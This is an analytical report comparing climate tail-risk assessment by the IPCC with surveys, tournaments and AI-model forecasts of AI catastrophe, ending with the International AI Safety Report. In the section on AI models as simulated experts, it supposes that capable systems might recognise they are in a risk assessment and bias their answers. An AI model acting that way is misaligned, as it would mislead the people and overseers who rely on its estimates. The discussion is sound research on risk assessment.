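The world had warmed by about 1.1°C by then, which was already within several of the ranges. The range for the Atlantic circulation is so wide that its best estimate is little use on its own, yet people repeat best estimates more readily than ranges. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 5* lists several thresholds between 1.5°C and 2°C, though it warns that the ranges are wide. Greenland and the coral reefs have the same estimated threshold, but the last column of the table shows that the change in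 Greenland would take a thousand times as long.

### A collapse described without a probability

The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science used a separate term, low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, for events like a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. It concluded that the circulation would very likely weaken during the 21st century and, with medium confidence, that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. According to the report, a collapse would probably shift the tropical rain belt south, weaken the African and Asian monsoons, and make Europe drier.

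The 2013 report had called a collapse during the century "very unlikely", which meant a probability of at most 10%. By 2021 the IPCC had more evidence and less trust in the models, so it replaced the likelihood with a level of confidence. This withdrew the numerical estimate, though a reader comparing the two reports might think that little had changed.

The description of a collapse's effects is a short storyline, a physically consistent account of an outcome without a probability. To build a longer one, authors assume that the circulation has collapsed, work out how rainfall would change in a region, trace the effects on harvests, food prices and other countries, and then ask how people could adapt. WMO calls storylines helpful where likelihoods are unknown, because planners can test a dam or a food reserve against a storyline without agreeing on its probability.

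The 2021 report also used storylines for extreme warming. It estimated a 90% chance that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) is between 2°C and 5°C, then considered what would happen if it were higher. Low emissions would probably keep warming below 2°C, but if the climate is very sensitive, warming could go well above 2°C even with low emissions.

Adding steps to a storyline makes it more vivid and easier to believe, but also less probable. If five independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The choice of storyline can also reflect who is writing it. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science*, note that accounts of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation usually emphasise cooling around the North Atlantic. The southward shift of tropical rain is a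 robust finding but has received less attention, and much of the research comes from rich northern countries.

The IPCC's term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" caused more trouble than the method. The glossary defines such an outcome as one whose probability is "low or not well known". That includes both an asteroid strike of a certain size, whose low probability astronomers can estimate, and a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, whose probability nobody can estimate. Participants at the 2025 workshop described by WMO agreed that "low likelihood" wrongly implies that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. They suggested calling events with poorly known probabilities "high impact potential" events. An AI assessment that listed loss of control under "low-likelihood risks" would have the same problem, since experts have not agreed that its likelihood is low.

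### Whether the IPCC plays down extremes

Brysse and colleagues, whose interviews about the 2007 sea-level range are discussed above, also argued more broadly in their 2013 paper that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". They reasoned that scientists value restraint and dispassion, which an alarming prediction can seem to lack, and so demand more evidence for it than for a reassuring one. Their examples included several effects of warming that had been at or above the high end of what the IPCC's physical scientists had projected.

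If the IPCC's estimates were unbiased, later evidence should raise them about as often as it lowers them. The thresholds for singular events have moved in the same direction at every update, which is consistent with bias. But estimates of Antarctic ice-cliff collapse went up in 2016 and down again a few years later, and very high climate sensitivities looked less likely in the 2021 report than before. A fair test would count the errors in each direction across a list of projections chosen in advance. Brysse and colleagues instead discussed cases where they already suspected a problem, so their work shows that the bias can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is.

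Governments may also influence how IPCC reports present risks, because they approve each summary line by line. They can change only how the summary presents the findings, and it must stay consistent with the underlying chapters. Of two scientists who worked on the 2001 report, Kevin Trenberth saw attempts to blunt the message at the approval meeting in Shanghai, while Richard Lindzen thought the summary understated the uncertainty in climate models. A US National Research Council committee examined the process that year and found that no change was made without the consent of the lead authors responsible, and that most changes had little effect. If anything, the summary put more emphasis on areas of major concern than the full report did, and less on the basis for the uncertainty.

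That is some evidence against a consistent bias towards reassurance, at least in 2001. Governments can still affect what readers see in other ways. The 2007 report updated the reasons for concern in its text but did not include a new burning embers chart, and some of its authors published one in a journal two years later. Authors who expect a long argument over a sentence may also leave it out of the draft, which a comparison of drafts would not detect.

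To measure attention, Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mention different temperatures. *Betting on the best case* (2021) found that warming of 3°C or more appeared less often than its probability would justify. A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that coverage had moved towards 2°C and below. Governments were partly responsible, since they set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C in the Paris Agreement and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Counting temperatures can also miss some discussion of high warming. A study that reports damage "under RCP8.5", the highest emissions scenario in the 2013 report, may be about 4°C of warming without mentioning the figure.

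Kemp and colleagues (2022) drew on this work in *Climate Endgame*, arguing that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, including the deaths of a tenth or more of humanity, societal collapse and extinction. They did not estimate how likely these outcomes were. They proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change and research on how warming could cause mass deaths through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. They were particularly interested in cascades, such as a failed harvest leading to a war. Physical scientists tend not to study such chains, and economists' models mostly omit them.

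### Weitzman's fat tails

*Climate Endgame* gives general reasons for studying the worst cases. The economist Martin Weitzman had already given a mathematical reason in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which showed that under some conditions the far tail of a distribution can determine the whole result of an analysis, however improbable the events in that tail are.

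In a simplified version, suppose that warming will certainly reach 3°C and may go higher. The probability density, which is the probability per degree, falls as the fourth power of the warming T. Damage rises as the fourth power. If damage at 3°C counts as 1 unit, then

density = 81/T⁴ and damage = T⁴/81

The 81 makes the probabilities add up to 1. Expected loss is probability density times damage, added up over all temperatures above 3°C. This product is 1 at every temperature, so each further degree adds one unit of expected loss, and the total has no limit.

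In the last column below, damage rises in the same way, but the density is "thin-tailed" and shrinks by a constant 63% with each degree.

| Highest warming counted | Chance of exceeding it, fat tail | Expected loss so far, fat tail | Expected loss so far, thin tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10°C | 2.7% | 7 | 4.7 |
| 20°C | 0.3% | 17 | 4.9 |
| 40°C | 0.04% | 37 | 4.9 |

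The two distributions give almost the same expected loss up to 6°C. Beyond that, the thin-tailed total soon levels off just below 5, while the fat-tailed total keeps rising.

Weitzman's own argument was more general. He showed that learning about an unknown spread from limited observations produces a fat tail, because the data can never rule out a much wider spread than the one observed. He also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the chance of catastrophe. He did not take this as literal advice. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy may depend mostly on assumptions about extremes that nobody can check.

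William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, replied that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the loss grows fast enough and without a ceiling. Real losses have a ceiling, since people can't lose more than everything they have. Societies also don't behave as if extinction were infinitely bad, or they would spend vastly more on watching for asteroids. Nordhaus also tried extreme settings in his model and got catastrophic results only when high climate sensitivity, steep damages and a lack of effective policy occurred together.

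The ceiling makes the expected loss finite. In the example, that loss is about 10 units if damage stops growing at 10°C, but more than doubles, to about 24, if damage stops growing at 20°C. Someone still has to choose the ceiling, with no evidence to guide them. So Nordhaus was right about the theorem, but Weitzman's practical worry remains. Weitzman's argument is also a reason to research the tail, since the narrower range for climate sensitivity in the 2021 report makes very high warming less probable.

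Some of the probabilities economists had used look low compared with the experts' answers. Kriegler and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Nordhaus and a co-author, who gave a 1.2% chance of losing a quarter of world output at 2.5°C of warming and a 6.8% chance at 6°C. The experts' lower bounds for the probability of tipping were many times higher. However, the two sets of probabilities are hard to compare because nobody knows how much output a tipping point would destroy, and some of the damage would occur centuries later.

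### The dispute over the highest emissions scenario

Burgess and colleagues (2022) answered Kemp and colleagues in a letter titled *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that plausible worst cases deserve study. But they argued that extreme outcomes were not neglected, because climate researchers had relied heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios for years.

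Critics mainly objected to RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that RCP8.5 generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Many studies had nonetheless presented it as what would happen without new climate policies. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered the likelihood of such high emissions low, given recent developments in energy, but still used the scenario throughout. By 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond specialists. That May, Carbon Brief published a factcheck of President Trump's false claims about the IPCC and RCP8.5 (*IPCC Archives*).

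The critics are right that scenarios should be labelled by how plausible they are. A study of RCP8.5 can be a useful stress test, but its results mislead readers who take them for a forecast. Extremes could seem both neglected and overused partly because researchers have run many simulations with very high emissions, while far fewer have asked what 4°C of warming would do to food supplies or political stability.

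Extreme warming is also possible with lower emissions. For a middle scenario, in which emissions stay near current levels until mid-century, the 2021 report gave a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming late this century and a 90% range of 2.1–3.5°C. If the climate is sensitive enough to greenhouse gases, warming could therefore pass 3°C, where Kemp and colleagues start counting it as extreme, without a boom in coal use. Readers need to know whether an author has assumed high emissions or high sensitivity, because governments can reduce emissions but can't change the climate's sensitivity.

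### The new chapter on abrupt change

The IPCC had discussed "surprises" since its first report in 1990, but in scattered places. The IPCC's contents list for the 2021 volume alone has separate parts on low-likelihood outcomes, storylines and tipping points. According to the Geneva Environment Network (2022), Switzerland backed a proposal in 2022 for a special report on tipping points, partly because the information was dispersed. After what Stocker and colleagues call "extensive debate and negotiation", the IPCC decided instead to give the subject its own chapter in its seventh assessment.

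The chapter's outline changed before the panel approved it. In January 2025 the scientists who lead Working Group I suggested the title "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system", in the IPCC's *Proposed Chapter outlines of the Working Group I contribution* (2025). The IPCC's *Decision 8 Working Group Outlines* (2025) gives the agreed title, which adds "low-likelihood" before "high impact events" and moves tipping points near the end, as an example of critical thresholds. The proposal also included an item on "case studies and storylines", which is not in the agreed chapter in the IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026). The word "storylines" was also removed from the chapter on climate services.

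None of these documents explains the changes, so they don't prove that governments wanted to play the subject down. The new wording might follow the IPCC's existing glossary. But after the panel added "low-likelihood" early in 2025, the November workshop of 73 scientists, including most of the chapter's authors, recommended dropping the term from the definition.

The same workshop recommended bringing storylines back. According to its report in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), participants wanted the three working groups to develop them together, tracing a tipping event through to its effects on people. They also suggested drawing the burning embers twice, once with tipping points crossed and once without. Drawing them twice seems especially useful for a combined assessment, because readers could see how much of a risk level comes from damage scientists understand and how much from an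 event whose probability they can't estimate. These recommendations to the authors are not IPCC policy.

The authors completed a first rough draft in February 2026 but still don't know when they have to finish. At a meeting in Ethiopia in October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options, all of which put the Working Group I report in April or May 2028. Governments disagree over whether all three volumes should be ready in 2028 for a UN review of progress on the Paris Agreement, or whether some should follow in 2029 to give authors more time.

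The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, a separate assessment, had 160 authors from 23 countries and did not need government approval. Its best-known finding is that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point, which it put at about 1.2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. The world had by then warmed by about 1.4°C. CCCA's *Tipping points discussion series* describes the reefs as heading towards long-term decline. The report also lowered its estimate of the threshold for the Amazon, where deforestation adds to the effect of warming, to as little as 1.5°C. It promotes "positive tipping points" too, such as a self-sustaining switch to clean technology.

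Other climate scientists are less convinced by this way of presenting the evidence. Gabriele Hegerl, who leads a separate assessment for the World Climate Research Programme, says in *Assessment paper on high impact climate events* that researchers disagree about the evidence for tipping and how much to worry about it. Hegerl cites, for example, Kopp and colleagues, who warn in the title of a 2025 paper that tipping points "confuse and can distract from urgent climate action". On reefs, Stocker and colleagues say only that some regions may already have crossed a threshold.

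Whichever account is right, reef loss is now hard to class as only a possible future catastrophe. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had estimated the threshold for reefs at 1.5°C only three years earlier, so the estimate had changed as well as the temperature. An assessor who classed reef loss as a tail risk in 2022 would now have bleaching surveys to report, but would still need a separate entry for the Atlantic circulation, which has been measured directly only since the 2000s.

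## Expert surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. It reports that in May and June 2026 a panel of experts put the chance that AI will cause one by 2050 at 2%. It also reports a combined estimate of 6% from four AI models given a similar question in September.

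Nobody can check either figure yet. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to draw on and no agreed model, so their answers depend heavily on who they are and how the organisers word the question.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied.

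The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the main question. In each version, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the stated cause was future AI advances, the median answer was 5%, both with and without the added phrase "within the next 100 years". When the stated cause was human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

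That last result is inconsistent with the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding probably exaggerates the difference, since people tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Critics have suggested that people worried about AI were more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

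This is reassuring about bias but less so about expertise. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have hardly considered a question have the same median answer as everyone else, that median may reflect a general sense that the risk is small but real more than it reflects knowledge of AI.

Questions about timing were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. The two questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to justify a 69-year gap. On the first question, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years when respondents named a year for a given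 probability, and after 34 years when they gave a probability for a given year. The organisers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. The organisers told some members of the public how unlikely other events were, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but they don't establish that percentages are the better format, and the two formats give an assessor answers that would lead to completely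 different policies.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. The 2023 figures are therefore best read as a record of opinion at that time. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold that policy view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

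### A tournament in which hardly anyone changed their mind

AI researchers know about AI but may not be good at forecasting. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 80 experts on AI and other global dangers with 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams where they could try to persuade each other.

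Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of argument had barely narrowed this eightfold difference. For a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Individual estimates varied much more. With seven answers of zero excluded, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

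Both groups in the tournament had weaknesses. Many of the experts came from circles already concerned with existential risk, and most superforecasters knew little about AI. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encouraged participants to think carefully about the consensus, which may be wrong.

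In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics studied the subject and debated it for eight weeks. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. However, the two groups gave 40% and 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was thus about how soon things could go wrong. A table that gives only the 2100 figures would make the sceptics look far less worried about AI than they were.

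### Who underestimated AI progress

The 2022 tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines. In 2025 the institute checked several dozen of these forecasts, including four about AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to AI performing as well as it did.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
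| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This weakens the case for trusting their low extinction figure because of their better forecasting records. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions the institute checked, and people with high estimates of existential risk made short-term forecasts no more accurately than people with low estimates.

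The four results are also weaker evidence than they look. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that pace would get all four wrong. Even a forecaster who predicted test scores perfectly could be wrong about how often a capable AI system will do serious harm, the main question the two groups needed to agree on.

### Forecasts that assume a given capability

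One way to separate these questions is to ask experts what would happen if AI reached a stated level of capability. The institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, did this for epidemics. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

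Most of the specialists expected this to happen only after 2030. Tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Most of the specialists had therefore misjudged the timing, but their estimate of the risk once it happened could still be right, and that estimate now applied. They also thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%.

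These numbers are unusually practical for an assessor. Raising the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because each one would kill more than 100,000 people. That is close to the 1,000 deaths a year from a counted harm in the invented example near the start of this report. An assessor can also use the estimate to identify measures a government could take. But the specialists had no data on how a troubleshooting score translates into attacks. The 0.3% baseline also means an average of one such epidemic every 333 years, and modern biology is too recent to confirm that rate.

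Conditional questions don't remove disagreement, however. In a 2026 working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute asked forecasters about the economy under different scenarios for AI progress. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI capability, rather than about how capable AI would become.

The same may not be true of catastrophes. In that case, a version of the IPCC's "burning embers" chart with AI capability on the vertical axis would be much harder to colour than the original. It would have to show how widely experts disagree at each level of capability, as well as where they think the risk becomes high.

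### The newest estimates

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began publishing results in 2025 and draws on more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. Because the organisers question the same people repeatedly, they largely avoid mistaking a change of respondents for a change of opinion, which can happen when comparing separate surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a fixed panel may also show which experts revise their views sensibly as evidence arrives.

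In the 2026 round, the experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so they attributed roughly half the risk to AI.

Even with a fixed panel, both the experts and their readers can misinterpret a question. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI collapses years of research into days or weeks. A commenter on the announcement argued that the report didn't support this summary and that the organisers had probably misreported the answers.

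The September figures come from AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that four leading models each search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale, and that the dashboard publishes the median. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

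| Elicitation | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | At least 10% of people killed by 2100 | 12% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | At least 10% of people killed by 2100 | 2% |
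| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts from several fields | At least 10% of people killed by 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10% of people killed by 2100 | 12.3% |

The two 5% figures for human experts describe different outcomes over different periods, so they aren't evidence of agreement. The tournament's 2022 expert group was smaller than LEAP's and included more people who worked on catastrophic risk, so the fall from 12% to 5% between the two doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

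AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters. An incident can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage, and the threshold for one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which implies a rate of $2.2 million per death. Assessors could use such a rate to put fraud losses and epidemic deaths on a single scale, but they would have to defend it, and it gives them no obvious way to include the distress caused by a sexual deepfake.

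### Language models as forecasters

Asking a chatbot for the probability of a catastrophe is less odd than it was three years ago, because AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which includes questions from prediction markets and questions generated from economic and conflict data.

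*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, practically a tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

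The ForecastBench comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line* objects that forecasters on the benchmark's market questions can see the current market price. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well by staying close to what the crowd already believes. No comparable price exists for an AI catastrophe in 2050, and the nearest substitutes are the surveys described above.

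AIRO's models may well find those surveys when they search the web, so their estimates are not independent of the human ones. The models' estimates are also not fully independent of each other, because two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, built all four models. Even so, the estimates for 2050 varied fivefold, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. By comparison, assuming faster growth in AI capabilities over the next six months than each model had forecast raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of only 1.42.

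In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi exercise in which language models replaced all the human experts, to put probabilities on doubts about a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Other people can rerun such a panel and read its reasoning, which they can't do with a private meeting of experts. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so a panel of its copies could agree on a wrong answer.

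*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to discuss the use of AI models as simulated experts. In some studies, models produced risk estimates that correlated closely with those of human experts. However, human experts disagree with one another, and a model could track their answers closely while sharing all their errors. The paper also describes a circularity, in that the systems estimating the risk have much the same design as the systems that might cause it. More capable systems might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers may reject the results anyway, because a chatbot lacks the institutional standing of a human expert.

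Simulated panels seem most useful for checking people's work. They can answer hundreds of questions, and an assessor could use them to find badly worded questions or inconsistent probabilities, such as the 5% and 10% in the AI Impacts survey. A government would have much less justification for citing AIRO's 6% as its main reason for a costly policy.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these numbers should have that role. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they go through three ways someone could justify a probability.

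Insurers can price car insurance because they have data on millions of past accidents. There are no past cases of AI-caused extinction, and estimates based on similar events, such as earlier technologies or the extinction of other species, vary with the events chosen. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but there is no such theory of AI and society. That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that numbers make look rigorous. They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill at forecasting events this rare, which nobody can measure.

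Someone could win forecasting contests for years while exaggerating every rare danger a hundredfold, and someone who understated rare dangers could do equally well. Contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an event is one in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the exaggeration adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the expected penalty for that question. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01, which is about a hundred times as much.

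Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine and dispute, and that an expert's private feeling that the risk is 10% doesn't qualify. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can become distorted when people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, criticises a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk explains the figure as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which is a much stronger claim because it shortens the period by more than half. Readers who examine the figure less closely than a critic does will probably be no more accurate.

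AI Impacts gives two answers to this kind of criticism. The first is that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if its exact figures are unreliable. The second is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the harm will be small, and AI Impacts prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It accepts that the figures are rough and recommends closer analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

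Forecasting records on other subjects offer some support to both sides. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened in 12 domains. Subjective probabilities can therefore be informative. But forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which are the ones most similar to AI catastrophe.

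Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about the headline numbers. An estimate that can change by a factor of nearly a million with the answer format can't justify a particular tax or licensing rule. Their case is weaker against narrower, conditional estimates, such as how much DNA screening would reduce the risk of an epidemic. Specialists can give reasons for these that others can examine, and some of the steps can be tested, as the o3 result showed. Narayanan and Kapoor also understate how much their preferred policies depend on probabilities. DNA screening has costs, so whether it is worthwhile when the risk is negligible depends on how low a risk must be to count as negligible.

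### What AI forecasters could borrow from seed questions

None of the elicitations described here gave more weight to experts with better scores, as Cooke's method does. The short-range questions of 2022 could have served as seed questions, and we can see roughly what weighting would have done.

A reader who trusts the two groups equally would estimate 1.7%, the average of 3% and 0.38%. The experts gave the four AI results an average probability of 24.6%, about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7%. If the reader treats those results as one piece of evidence, the experts' weight rises from 50% to about 72% and the pooled estimate becomes 2.3%. If the four results were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to about 65, the experts' weight would exceed 98%, and the estimate would be close to 3%.

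Weighting therefore raises the pooled estimate by between a third and three-quarters. That is about as much as it changed some of the ice-sheet results, but small compared with the other uncertainties. For example, taking the geometric mean of the two medians instead of the ordinary average gives 1.1%. The calculation also gives the experts more weight for foreseeing faster progress. This assumes that their foresight makes them better judges of extinction risk, which the 2025 check gives little reason to believe.

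The scores would be more useful for judging individuals. LEAP asks the same people about many near-term developments, so its organisers will eventually have enough answers to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow. The four AI questions asked in 2022 were too few for this. A better set of questions would cover AI test scores but also matters such as security incidents and how long companies take to fix a known weakness, because forecasts of harm depend on how people respond to AI as well as on what it can do.

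AI forecasters could also model questions about dependence between risks on those from the 2018 ice-sheet workshops. For example, they could ask experts, if AI makes biological attacks much easier, how much more likely it is to make attacks on hospitals or power grids easier too. An assessor who adds up separate risk estimates needs to know this, since the same jump in capability could worsen several risks at once.

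The preparation before those workshops may be the easiest part for AI surveys to copy. It didn't prevent every misreading, and most respondents to AI surveys answer alone and online, where they have to decide for themselves what "severe disempowerment" means. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, but it still can't tell how much of its 5% refers to extinction. Separate questions about extinction and permanent loss of control would show this and take respondents perhaps another minute.

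## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report is the first official attempt to do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support it. The British government provides the secretariat, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. All three cover AI-enabled fraud and sexual deepfakes as well as biological attacks and loss of control. None defines its terms for likelihood as probabilities or sets out levels of confidence.

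### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly ran working groups and projects. The idea returned after ChatGPT's release. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for an AI body similar to the IPCC. A month later, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an independent expert panel to inform governments about AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, cited the IPCC when he proposed the expert panel that Bengio came to lead.

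*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes a group of 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the summary line by line, so the work is much faster and no country can block a sentence. But governments can more easily ignore findings they haven't approved, and every edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it. The United States had a panel member in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the 29 countries listed in 2026. China appears in all three editions.

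Like the IPCC, Bengio's team usually avoids recommending policies. However, the 2026 edition recommends that developers not release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without first evaluating the risks. Most experts would probably agree with this recommendation.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

AI changes much faster than the climate. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced the first test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note saying that, on a test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the assessment.

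An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, so an AI assessment on that schedule would be badly out of date when it appeared. Even a yearly report proved too slow, so in October and November 2025 the team published two short updates between editions, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards and risk management. But publishing more often leaves other researchers less time to check new results. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that some of the sources had not been peer reviewed.

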